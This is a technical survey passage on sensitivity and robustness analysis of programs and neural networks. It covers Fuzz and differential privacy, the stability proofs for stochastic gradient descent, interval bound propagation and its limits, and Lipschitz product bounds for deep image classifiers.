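The check that compares two branches at the guard's boundary can handle programs that Fuzz cannot. It shows that "if x > 2 then x/2 else −5x + 11" is continuous, which leads to a constant of 5, whereas Fuzz can only assign the program an infinite sensitivity. The same is true of Bubble Sort as programmers normally write it. The boundary check can also prove that x² is continuous, although x² has no global constant. Fuzz does not check whether two branches agree, so a person checked this once for cswp before any program used it.

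Fuzz is more useful for data that changes in whole units. For example, a program might count the patients over 40 in a hospital database. The distance between two databases is the number of rows that appear in one but not the other, so no change is smaller than 1 and every function on these databases is trivially continuous. Chaudhuri and colleagues place arrays of different lengths infinitely far apart, so their constants cannot bound the effect of adding a patient. In Fuzz, filtering the rows and counting them each have sensitivity 1, so the whole program has sensitivity 1.

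This program tests whether a real number, the age, is above 40, but the test is harmless because the distance between two databases is the number of rows that appear in only one of them, however similar those rows are. A row that appears in both databases gives the same answer in both. A patient whose recorded age changes from 40 to 41 counts as one row removed and another added, a distance of 2.

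Fuzz also handles functions that take other functions as arguments. For example, `map` applies a given function to every item of a list, and the type of `map` guarantees that if the given function is 1-sensitive, the resulting function on lists is too.

### Noise in proportion to sensitivity

Reed and Pierce designed Fuzz for differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people. A randomised query is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's row changes the probability of any set of results by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. If a result published without someone's data would give them a 5% chance of being refused health insurance, including their data raises that chance to at most about 5.5%.

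The usual method computes the true answer and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/k). The average size of the noise is k. If the query has sensitivity c, one row can change the true answer by at most c, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(c/k). Setting k = c/ε limits this factor to e^ε, so the noise needed is proportional to the sensitivity.

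For the number of patients over 40, c is 1, so ε = 0.1 requires noise with an average magnitude of 10. This does little harm if the true answer is in the thousands. The query "is John Doe over 40?", with answer 0 or 1, also has sensitivity 1 and gets the same noise, which hides the answer. Multiplying the answer by 1,000 doesn't help, because it also multiplies the sensitivity, and therefore the noise, by 1,000.

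Underestimating the sensitivity leads to too little noise, which breaks the privacy guarantee. *Forte* reports that researchers have documented such underestimates in deployed privacy libraries, including some that involve the difference between replacing a row and adding or removing one.

Fuzz can also express privacy as a sensitivity. Reed and Pierce define the distance between two probability distributions as the largest value of |ln(p/q)|/ε, where p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same result. With this distance, a randomized function is ε-differentially private exactly when it is 1-sensitive, so type checking a program proves that it is private.

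One example program in Fuzz is k-means, which groups data points around k centres. Each round assigns every point to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. The private version makes three noisy queries per round, for the two coordinate totals and the number of points in each group. Each round therefore uses the data three times, and the program's type shows a privacy loss of 3ε per round, or 6ε for two rounds. With 12,500 artificial points and 6ε = 0.05, the program usually came reasonably close to the true centres.

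### Other distances, rounding and run-time checks

Adding up counts is wasteful for Euclidean distance. Suppose f takes two numbers and is 1-sensitive in Euclidean distance, and let

g(x, y) = f(2x, y) + f(2y, x)

Each call to f receives inputs that have moved at most twice as far as (x, y), so adding the calls gives a sensitivity of 4. This bound is higher than necessary, because no change in (x, y) doubles in both calls. The four numbers 2x, y, 2y and x together move exactly √5 times as far as (x, y), and adding the two results contributes a factor of at most √2. The sensitivity is therefore at most √10, or about 3.16. *Bunched Fuzz* (wunder, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2023) presents a type system that supports such calculations by recording how the distances of each group of variables combine.

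*Numerical Fuzz* (Kellison and Hsu, 2024) uses sensitivity to bound rounding errors. It measures the distance between two positive numbers as |ln(x/y)|, which is close to the relative error when the error is small. Squaring has sensitivity 2 under this distance, because ln(x²/y²) = 2 ln(x/y), but it has no finite sensitivity under the usual distance |x − y|. Suppose a program computes x⁴ by squaring twice, and each rounding adds an error of at most u. The second squaring doubles the first rounding error and adds its own, so the total error is at most 3u. If the input already has an error of at most v, the bound becomes 3u + 4v.

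Some sensitivities depend on values that the compiler does not know. A function that adds v to itself n times has sensitivity n in v, but Fuzz must treat the sensitivity as infinite if n is unknown. *Gradual Sensitivity Typing* (Arquez, Toro and Tanter, 2025) lets the programmer write a question mark for the sensitivity and leave the check until the program runs. If another function accepts only arguments of sensitivity 10 or less, the program runs normally for n = 10 and stops with an error for n = 11. The programmer can also give a range, such as 1 to 3. A finite upper limit restores the guarantee that two similar runs either both finish or both fail to finish. This matters for privacy because a crash can reveal something about the data.

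### Reasoning about two runs at once

A relational logic is a set of proof rules for statements about two runs of a program. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2018), in *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs*, developed one called EpRHL for programs that make random choices.

When programs make random choices, the distance between two outputs depends on how those choices match up. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and adds 1 to its input for heads or subtracts 1 for tails, and two runs both start from 5. With separate coins, the outputs are 2 apart half the time and equal otherwise, so their average distance is 1. If the runs share a coin, the distance is always 0, and each run still gets heads or tails with equal probability. A coupling is a way of matching two runs that preserves the probabilities of each.

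A program has expected sensitivity (α, β) if, for any two inputs at distance d, the outputs can be coupled so that their average distance is at most αd + β. These bounds compose, so running a second program with expected sensitivity (α′, β′) after the first gives an average distance of at most α′(αd + β) + β′.

### The stability of stochastic gradient descent

The main example in EpRHL is stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks. The algorithm repeatedly picks one of n training examples at random and updates the weights w by

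w ← w − αₜ × (gradient of the loss on that example)

where the loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the error on an example, and αₜ is the step size at step t. Here the program is the training procedure and its input is the training set. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most ε. A stable algorithm performs about as well on new examples as on its training set.

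The proof, which follows a 2016 argument by Hardt and colleagues, makes four assumptions:

- The loss on each example is L-Lipschitz in the weights.
- The gradient of the loss is β-Lipschitz in the weights.
- The loss is convex in the weights, so its graph curves upward like a bowl.
- Every step size is between 0 and 2/β.

If two training sets differ in one example, we can couple the training runs so that both always pick the same position in their lists. At each step, they pick the position where the examples differ with probability 1/n. Each gradient has length at most L, so each run moves its weights by at most αₜL, and the distance between the two sets of weights grows by at most 2αₜL.

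Otherwise both runs use the same example, and the distance does not grow. For example, the loss βw²/2 with a single weight w has gradient βw, so a step multiplies the distance between two weights by |1 − αₜβ|, which is at most 1 when αₜ is between 0 and 2/β.

On average, then, step t adds at most 2αₜL/n to the distance. Both runs start from the same weights, so after T steps the expected distance is at most (2L/n)(α₀ + … + α_{T−1}). The loss changes by at most L times this distance, which gives the stability bound

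ε = (2L²/n) × (α₀ + … + α_{T−1})

With 50,000 examples, 100,000 steps of size 0.01 and L = 1, ε is 0.04. With 2.5 million steps, the bound reaches 1, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

The assumptions exclude most neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. For a loss that curves downward, such as −βw²/2, each step multiplies the distance between the runs by 1 + αₜβ, so they move apart even on identical examples. Barthe and colleagues outline a proof for non-convex losses that needs rapidly shrinking steps and an extra rule. The proof relies on the steps probably being small by the time the two runs reach the differing example. It still requires a Lipschitz gradient, which ReLU networks generally lack because the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1.

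### A shorter proof with a loop invariant

Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity*, obtain the same bound more simply. Their calculus starts with a distance on the outputs and works backwards through the program, turning it into an upper bound that depends on the inputs. For a loop, the user supplies an invariant, a quantity that must not increase on average during a pass. For gradient descent, it is

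distance between the weights + (2L/n) × (αₜ + … + α_{T−1})

The second term is the most that the remaining steps can add. During step t, the expected distance grows by at most 2αₜL/n, and the second term falls by exactly that amount. The distance starts at 0, so the invariant initially equals the bound on the final distance, and multiplying that bound by L gives ε. The EpRHL proof needs a special rule that splits each step into two cases and weights them by their probabilities. The calculus doesn't need this rule because its rule for random sampling already averages over all n examples.

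Aguirre and colleagues also prove that the expected distance between the estimates of two runs shrinks in TD(0), an algorithm that estimates the future reward from each state of an environment. Each sweep through the states multiplies this distance by at most 1 − α + αγ, where α is the step size and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. For α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.95, so after 100 sweeps the expected distance is less than 1% of its initial value.

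The basic rules of the calculus give an infinite bound whenever two runs take different branches. With ReLU written as a conditional, the bound for inputs of −0.001 and 0.001 is infinite, although the outputs differ by only 0.001. Aguirre and colleagues add rules for runs that branch differently, but these do not cover every program. *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality* (2025) proves that a later logic, eRHL, can derive every valid statement about programs that finish with probability 1, provided the quantity the statement bounds at the end is a bounded one.

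## Interval bounds through a branch and through a small network

An interval bound gives a lower and an upper limit for an output when the inputs stay within stated ranges. Interval arithmetic computes it by running a program on ranges instead of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their difference is [a − d, b − c]. Multiplying a range by a constant multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative. ReLU never decreases, so it maps [a, b] to [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]. If some values in a range satisfy a guard and others don't, the analysis runs both branches and returns the smallest interval that contains both results. The method is sound because the range at every step contains all the values that can occur there.

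Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, traces early forms of interval arithmetic to 1924 and 1931, and its modern development to R. E. Moore's dissertation. The method applies to discontinuous programs as well as continuous ones, but continuity affects how the bounds behave as the input range shrinks.

### The same ranges through a program and a network

Take the threshold program, which returns 0 below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, and the network

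N(x) = A − B, where A = ReLU(2x − 0.5) and B = ReLU(2x − 1.5)

The network returns 0 up to x = 0.25, climbs with slope 2, and stays at 1 from x = 0.75 onwards.

For inputs in [0.4, 0.6], the program's guard can be true or false, so the program's output interval is [0, 1]. In the network, 2x − 0.5 lies in [0.3, 0.7], and so does A. Since 2x − 1.5 lies in [−0.7, −0.3], B is 0. The network's output interval is therefore [0.3, 0.7], with width 0.4. If the inputs lie in [0.499, 0.501], a range one hundredth as wide, the network's interval shrinks to [0.498, 0.502], with width 0.004. The program's interval is still [0, 1], and no sound analysis could give a smaller one, because the program returns both 0 and 1 on this range.

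The comparison is different away from the jump. On [0.8, 1.0], the guard is false for every input, and the analysis finds that the program returns exactly 1. The network also returns exactly 1, but its computed interval is much wider. A lies in [1.1, 1.5] and B in [0.1, 0.5], so interval subtraction gives [1.1 − 0.5, 1.5 − 0.1] = [0.6, 1.4].

| Input range | Program: interval | Network: true range | Network: interval |
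|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | [0, 1] | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| [0.499, 0.501] | [0, 1] | [0.498, 0.502] | [0.498, 0.502] |
| [0.8, 1.0] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| [0.899, 0.901] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [0.996, 1.004] |

### Dependency error

The lower limit of 0.6 combines the smallest A, which occurs at x = 0.8, with the largest B, which occurs at x = 1.0. No single input produces both. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each quantity, so it loses the fact that A and B depend on the same x. The simplest example of this loss is x − x, which is always 0. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, point out that interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] when x lies in [0, 1].

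The size of the error depends on how one writes the function. Kearfott's example is x(x − 1) on [0, 1], whose true range is [−1/4, 0]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 0] for this form, [−1, 1] for the equivalent x² − x, and the exact range for (x − 1/2)² − 1/4, because x occurs only once in that last form.

Networks can be rewritten in the same way. The formula

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(2x − 0.5))

computes the same function as N, with one ReLU inside the other. On [0.8, 1.0] the inner ReLU lies in [1.1, 1.5], so the outer one receives a negative number and returns 0. The result is exactly 1. Since x occurs only once and every step is monotonic, this form gives the exact range on every input interval.

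A Lipschitz constant gives another bound, which is sometimes tighter. N has constant 2 and N(0.9) = 1, so on [0.8, 1.0] its output must lie within 0.2 of 1, a range half as wide as the interval bound for A − B. On [0, 0.2], the interval bound is tighter. It is exactly 0 because A and B are both inactive throughout, while the constant and the value at 0.1 give a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Both kinds of bound are sound, so an analysis can compute both and keep the overlap.

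### Why the error shrinks with the input

Dependency error on [0.8, 1.0] adds a width of 0.8. On [0.899, 0.901], which is one hundredth as wide, it adds 0.008. The classical theorem behind this goes back to Moore. Suppose an expression combines operations that are Lipschitz on the region of interest, and write F(X) for the interval it gives on an input interval X. Then there is a number L such that

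width(F(X)) ≤ L × width(X)

for every X in the region. F(X) always contains the true range, so the error, which is the extra width, is also at most L × width(X).

The proof bounds how much each step of the calculation can widen an interval. Adding two intervals adds their widths. Multiplying an interval by a constant c multiplies its width by |c|. ReLU never increases a width. Multiplying two variable quantities gives a width of at most |X| × width(Y) + |Y| × width(X), where |X| and |Y| are the largest absolute values in X and Y, which are finite on a bounded region. Each step therefore enlarges widths by at most a bounded factor, and so does any fixed number of steps.

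For N, the intervals for A and B can each be twice as wide as the input interval. The subtraction adds their widths, so L is 4. The input [0.8, 1.0] reaches this limit, since it has width 0.2 and gives an output interval of width 0.8. Writing the same function as a different expression can change L but not the Lipschitz constant. The nested form of N has L = 2, which equals its Lipschitz constant.

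The threshold program has no such L. Its output interval has width 1 on every range with 0.5 in its interior, however narrow.

### Splitting the input

The theorem also shows how to get a better bound on a wide range. Cut X into n equal pieces, bound each piece separately, and take the smallest interval that contains all the results. The upper end of this interval comes from one of the pieces. The interval for that piece has width at most L × width(X)/n and contains at least one true output, so its upper end can exceed the true maximum by no more than this width. The same holds at the lower end. The total error is therefore at most

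2L × width(X)/n

and tends to 0 as n grows. Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, prove this convergence in a form that the proof assistant Isabelle has checked.

Suppose we want to prove that N stays above 0.9 on [0.8, 1.0]. Treating the whole range as a single interval gives a lower bound of only 0.6 on the output, which is too low. Splitting the range into five pieces of width 0.04 gives output bounds of [0.92, 1.08] on each piece, which completes the proof.

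*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) uses the same error bound to justify a verifier called ReluVal. Its printed formula pairs the first piece of each input's range with the first piece of every other input's range, the second with the second, and so on, which covers only the diagonal of the region. Covering the whole region takes nᵈ boxes when each of d inputs is split into n pieces. With ten pieces per input, five inputs need 100,000 boxes. For a 784-pixel image, even halving each pixel's range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

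ReluVal reduces the number of cuts in two ways. It estimates how strongly each input can affect the output and first cuts the range of the input with the largest possible effect. If the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range.

ReluVal also reduces dependency error directly by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. On [0.8, 1.0], A and B are both always active, so ReluVal keeps them as 2x − 0.5 and 2x − 1.5 and subtracts them to get exactly 1. When a ReLU may be active or inactive, ReluVal has to replace a formula with a number, and some of the error returns. On [0.7, 0.8], for example, B may be active or inactive, and ReluVal computes [0.8, 1.1] although the true range is [0.9, 1].

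On 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs, ReluVal was up to 200 times faster than Reluplex, a verifier based on a logical solver. ReluVal rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so its bounds stay sound despite floating-point rounding. Some of the counterexamples that Reluplex had reported were caused by rounding errors.

### Splitting a program by path

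Cutting the input range into smaller pieces does not help at a jump, because some piece still contains inputs on both sides of it. Program analysis can instead split at the guard and follow each control-flow path separately. Consider

if x < 0.5 then y := 0 else y := 1  
if x < 0.5 then z := y else z := 1 − y

Here z is always 0, because every input takes the same branch in both lines. If the analysis merges the branches after the first line, y lies in [0, 1], and both branches of the second line then give [0, 1] for z. Narrowing the input range around 0.5 does not reduce this error of 1. If the analysis tracks each path separately, it finds y = 0 for x < 0.5 and y = 1 for x ≥ 0.5, with z = 0 in both cases.

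An analysis can also keep a union of intervals. After the first line, y is either 0 or 1. If the program then computes 1/(y − 0.5), an analysis that keeps the single interval [0, 1] falsely warns of division by zero, while one that keeps the union gets the correct results, −2 and 2. Brucker and Stell formalise arithmetic on such lists of intervals, including division.

Each conditional in a program can double the number of paths, as can each ReLU in a network, so a practical analysis must merge some of them.

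Keeping paths apart makes the analysis more accurate, but the jump disappears only if the branches agree at the boundary, as in the continuity proofs. The second line of the two-line program above makes them agree by setting z to 0 on both paths. The branches of the earlier program "if x > 2 then x/2 else −5x + 11" also agree at the boundary. On [1.99, 2.01], its upper branch gives values up to 1.005 and its lower branch values from 1 to 1.05. The combined interval is [1, 1.05], and it shrinks towards 1 as the input range narrows around 2.

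### A ramp of slope one million

Continuity guarantees that the interval will shrink eventually, but a network can be so steep that this is of no practical use. Consider

ReLU(10⁶(x − 0.5) + 0.5) − ReLU(10⁶(x − 0.5) − 0.5)

which climbs from 0 to 1 over a range one millionth wide. On [0.499, 0.501] its true range is [0, 1], the same as for the threshold program. The interval bound is far worse, [−999.5, 1000.5]. Even on [0.8, 1.0], where the network always returns 1, intervals give [−199,999, 200,001]. They give exactly 1 for the branching program.

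The convergence theorem still applies, with L equal to 2 million. It guarantees an output interval no wider than 0.1 only if the input interval is no wider than 5 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing [0.4, 0.6] into equal intervals of that width produces four million pieces.

Writing the steep ramp with one ReLU inside the other removes all the dependency error. The output bound is then [0, 1] on [0.499, 0.501] and exactly 1 on [0.8, 1.0], as for the branching program. No rewriting can tighten the bound near 0.5, because the ramp itself takes every value from 0 to 1 there.

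### Absolute weights and depth

In an affine layer, the width of an output depends only on the absolute values of the weights. Brucker and Stell prove the rule for two terms:

width(aX + bY) = |a| × width(X) + |b| × width(Y)

For a whole layer, the output widths are the input widths multiplied by the matrix |W|, which contains the absolute value of every weight. The bound therefore adds the magnitudes of large positive and negative weights even when their effects cancel in the function.

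For a single layer with independent inputs, this calculation is exact for each output. If the weights are 3 and −2, the output is largest when the first input is at its maximum and the second is at its minimum, which is possible because the inputs are independent. Errors arise in later layers because the first layer's outputs depend on the same inputs and cannot all reach their extremes together.

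Suppose each layer turns the plane by 45 degrees, so that it maps (x, y) to roughly (0.71x − 0.71y, 0.71x + 0.71y). Eight such layers return every point to where it started. But in every layer the absolute weights of each output add up to √2, so the intervals are 16 times too wide after eight layers and 256 times too wide after sixteen. The same happens in a ReLU network if large added constants keep all its units active. Kearfott describes this as the wrapping effect, in which a box has to enclose a tilted shape at every step, and warns that the overestimate can grow exponentially. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives the rotation network's exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant, since every rotation has spectral norm 1.

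The number of steps is at least known in advance. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that even recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly, apply it only once per input element.

### Training a network for tight intervals

To certify an image classifier, a verifier gives each pixel an interval of ε on either side of its actual value and passes the intervals through the network. If the resulting bounds show that the correct class keeps the highest score, no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the label. This usually fails for networks trained in the ordinary way because the bounds are too wide.

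In 2018 Gowal and colleagues made the interval bounds part of training, a method known as interval bound propagation or IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the procedure. For each training image, the method computes a lower limit on the gap between the correct score and every other score. It then computes the loss as if these limits were the actual gaps, which gives an upper bound on the worst loss within the allowed changes. Training minimises

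κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case bound

where κ falls gradually from 1 to 0. Meanwhile ε rises from 0 to its final value, over hundreds of passes through the data, to keep training stable. The loss falls when the intervals become tighter, so training favours weights for which the simple calculation works well.

On CIFAR-10, a test set of small photographs in ten classes, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of the images at a radius of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 49.49%. Baader and colleagues observe that the best networks without certificates exceeded 95% accuracy.

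*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrains and retunes such methods under common conditions, shows how much training affects what one can prove. The table gives its results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.3. Adversarial training searches for damaging changes to each image and trains the network on the changed images, without computing bounds. TAPS is a newer method that builds on IBP.

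| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.43% | 93.83% | About 0% |
| IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |

The adversarially trained network resists attacks almost as well as the others, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. This shows that proofs about the network are hard to find, not that it is fragile. For the network trained with IBP, certified accuracy is within half a percentage point of accuracy under attack. Better tuning raised plain IBP from a published 93.10% to 93.80%, which is a much larger difference than the 0.15 points between it and TAPS.

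In 2026 the leading certified training methods still rely on IBP. Kaulen and colleagues call this perhaps surprising, given how loose its bounds are. The newer methods mix IBP with adversarial training. For example, SABR passes only a small box through the network, placed around a damaging change that an attack has found, while MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss under attack. These shortcuts do not weaken the final certificates, because a separate verifier checks the trained network over the whole range of allowed changes.

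Kaulen and colleagues compare the methods across the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, instead of at one setting chosen by each method's developers. They find that many published results came from poorly tuned training, and that most methods could improve on their reported figures. With equal tuning, the progress of recent years looks much smaller, especially at large radii. SABR generally does best when ordinary accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does.

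### Which functions intervals can certify

Baader and colleagues prove that accurate networks with tight intervals exist, even though certified accuracy on photographs is low. For every continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose output interval on each box of inputs in the region has ends within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

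The construction divides the range of f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2. If f runs from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.1, there are 20 slices of height 0.05. A small network for each slice computes the fraction of that slice that lies below the graph, and the full network adds up the slices. Each slice's output passes through the clipping formula 1 − ReLU(1 − r), which keeps its interval within [0, 1], so each slice adds an error of at most its height. Slices well below the values of f on the box give exactly 1, and slices well above them give exactly 0. Only two slices can be wrong at each end of the interval, so the error there is at most 2 × δ/2 = δ.

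*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to the sigmoid and most other common activation functions. The proof multiplies the activation's input by a large number until its graph is close to a step. The sigmoid, for instance, is within 0.01 of its limits once its input is beyond 4.6 in either direction, so fitting the transition into a range of 0.01 requires a multiplier of 920. The difference of two such steps is close to 1 on one cell of a grid and close to 0 away from it, and the network combines many of these differences. Its interval bounds are tight even though its parts are nearly as steep as branches. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a result of this kind for networks that compute with rounded numbers.

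Neither theorem provides a practical way to build a classifier. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so ten steps per pixel for a 784-pixel image give 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Wang and colleagues also show that no efficient construction exists, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Such a construction would give an efficient way to estimate the range of any network, which they prove is harder than the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

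Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit that applies to networks of any size. Suppose a network must give a negative score at −2, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2. The midpoints between neighbours are −1 and 1, so a perfectly robust network gives the right sign at every input less than 1 away from any of the three points. The function 1 − |x| does this, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this full robustness for any ReLU network.

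By continuity, such a network must be 0 at −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two inputs, then for some interval strictly between them, the output interval contains that value. So on some interval inside (−1, 1), the bound includes 0 and fails to prove that the network is positive, although it is. For 1 − |x|, written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the bound on [−r, r] is [1 − 2r, 1], which proves a positive score only for r below 1/2, although the score is positive on [−r, r] for every r below 1.

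This is consistent with the theorem of Baader and colleagues. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, some network allows the proof, but a radius closer to 1 may need a different network. The impossibility result applies to a single network that must work for all these radii.

Networks with one hidden layer have a stronger limit. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels and a fixed robustness radius α of at most 1. They show that interval arithmetic cannot prove any such network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is 9 points for α = 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly, so the limit comes from interval arithmetic rather than from what the network can compute.

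Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem supports this explanation only weakly, because image benchmarks require proofs at one small radius, not at every radius up to the midpoint between two images. The one-layer theorem does use a fixed radius, but the classifiers in these benchmarks have many layers. Wang and colleagues prove that finding a suitable network is hard in the general case, and this difficulty is at least as plausible an explanation for the gap.

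## Deep image networks and the product of layer norms

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, or product bound, takes little computing and holds for every input, but it is usually enormous for deep image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. To see how far such changes could grow inside a network, they computed the spectral norm of each layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier from 2012.

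| Layer | Spectral norm | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

If the ReLU and pooling steps between these layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, AlexNet's constant is at most about 793,000. This bound is large only because it is the product of eight moderate layer constants. The exponential constant for the Floyd–Warshall program arose in the same way. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that a large product does not prove that damaging small changes to the input exist, because it is only an upper limit.

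Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, obtained a product of 36.2 million for AlexNet with different weights. They found each layer's norm with the power method, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the weight matrix W, then by W's transpose, and rescales it to length 1. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Their tighter method, SeqLip, lowered the AlexNet figure to 5.45 million.

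### Layers that stretch different directions

The product of the layer norms is exact only if some input direction is stretched by the maximum amount at every layer. Suppose one layer maps (x, y) to (2x, 0.5y) and the next maps (x, y) to (0.5x, 2y). Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But together they return (x, y) unchanged, so the true norm is 1. If the pair is repeated to make 20 layers, the bound grows to 2^20, about a million, while the true norm is still 1.

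Putting ReLUs between the layers does not remove this problem. As Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write it, the slope of a ReLU network at an input x is a matrix product

W_ℓ D_ℓ(x) … W₁ D₁(x) W₀

where each D(x) is diagonal, with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. A D matrix can delete coordinates, but it has little power to turn one layer's favourite direction into the next layer's.

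SeqLip takes neighbouring layers in pairs. It splits the stretching of each inner layer into two equal factors (2 becomes √2 × √2) and gives one to the pair on each side. It then finds the largest norm of each pair over all patterns of active units, and multiplies these maxima. For the alternating layers above, SeqLip gives 1 for two layers and 2 for any larger even number of layers.

With 20 units in a layer, SeqLip can try all 2²⁰ patterns, about a million, but AlexNet's layers are far too wide for that. Scaman and Virmaux therefore searched for the worst pattern by gradient ascent, which can miss it, and kept only the 200 largest stretching factors of each layer. Both shortcuts can only lower the result, so 5.45 million is an estimate of the SeqLip bound, not a proven limit.

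They also calculated how much SeqLip could lower the bound in an ideal case. Suppose each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and these directions are random. Even the best pattern of active units then passes on only 1/π of the stretch from one layer to the next. Over AlexNet's seven activation layers, this would lower the bound by a factor of π⁷, about 3,000, but the actual improvement was less than a factor of 7. Real layers stretch many directions by similar amounts, so a change that isn't aligned with the next layer's most stretched direction may still be stretched nearly as much along another.

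Another method, which Pintore and Després take from earlier work by Combettes and Pesquet, computes the norms of groups of layers. It rewrites each D as (I + Z)/2, where I is the identity matrix and Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. With one activation layer, the slope becomes

(W₁W₀ + W₁ZW₀)/2

and its norm is at most half of ‖W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₀‖. For the pair of layers above, this is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The full product of norms counts for only half of the result, and in a network with ℓ activation layers it counts for only 1/2^ℓ. But the formula then has 2^ℓ terms.

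### Inactive units, biases and scale

An inactive ReLU blocks all changes that reach it, and the product bound ignores this. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme example:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

The product bound is a million, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Because y is never negative, the second ReLU never becomes active and z is always 0.

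The product bound does not depend on the biases, the fixed numbers that a layer adds, even though they set where each unit switches on. Consider a network with one input and 20 hidden units, each computing ReLU(x − b) with its own threshold b. The output adds ten of these units and subtracts the other ten. Both weight matrices have norm √20, so the product bound is 20 whatever the thresholds are. If the ten added units switch on at 0 and the ten subtracted units at 1, the slope between 0 and 1 is 10. If added and subtracted units switch on alternately, the slope never exceeds 1. If they all switch on at the same point, the output is always 0. Kuang and colleagues prove that the resulting gap between the bound and the true Lipschitz constant can grow in proportion to the number of units in a layer.

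The bound also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, the function ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) has a Lipschitz constant and a product bound of √2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(100x) = 100 ReLU(x), but raises the product bound to about 100. Larger factors can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large without changing what the network computes.

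Rescaling can also make the bound smaller. For a three-layer network trained on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues searched for better scales and lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method, which uses more information about the activations, took almost five minutes to reach 17.88. Rescaling alone therefore achieved slightly more than half of the semidefinite method's reduction.

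### Ten random layers

A network with random weights shows how fast the product can separate from the typical behaviour. He initialization, a standard way to choose a ReLU network's weights before training, draws the weights of a layer with N inputs and N outputs from a normal distribution with variance 2/N. For large N, the spectral norm of such a matrix is close to 2√2, or about 2.83. Ten layers therefore have a product bound of about

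(2√2)¹⁰ = 2¹⁵ = 32,768

The average squared gain, however, is 1. For an input x of length |x|, each entry of Wx has variance 2|x|²/N, so the N squared entries add up to 2|x|² on average. On average, half of the entries are negative, and ReLU sets them to 0, which leaves |x|². The same holds for each layer, so after ten layers the average squared length is still |x|².

The Lipschitz constant depends on the worst input and the worst direction, so this average does not determine it. In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) bounded the constant from above and below for a network with d inputs, L hidden layers of equal width and a single output. Their upper bound on the expected constant contains the factor (2√2)^L, the same 2.83 per layer as the product bound. For wide enough networks, the constant is very likely to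 be at least √d/4, which does not depend on depth. These theorems left open whether the constant grows exponentially with depth.

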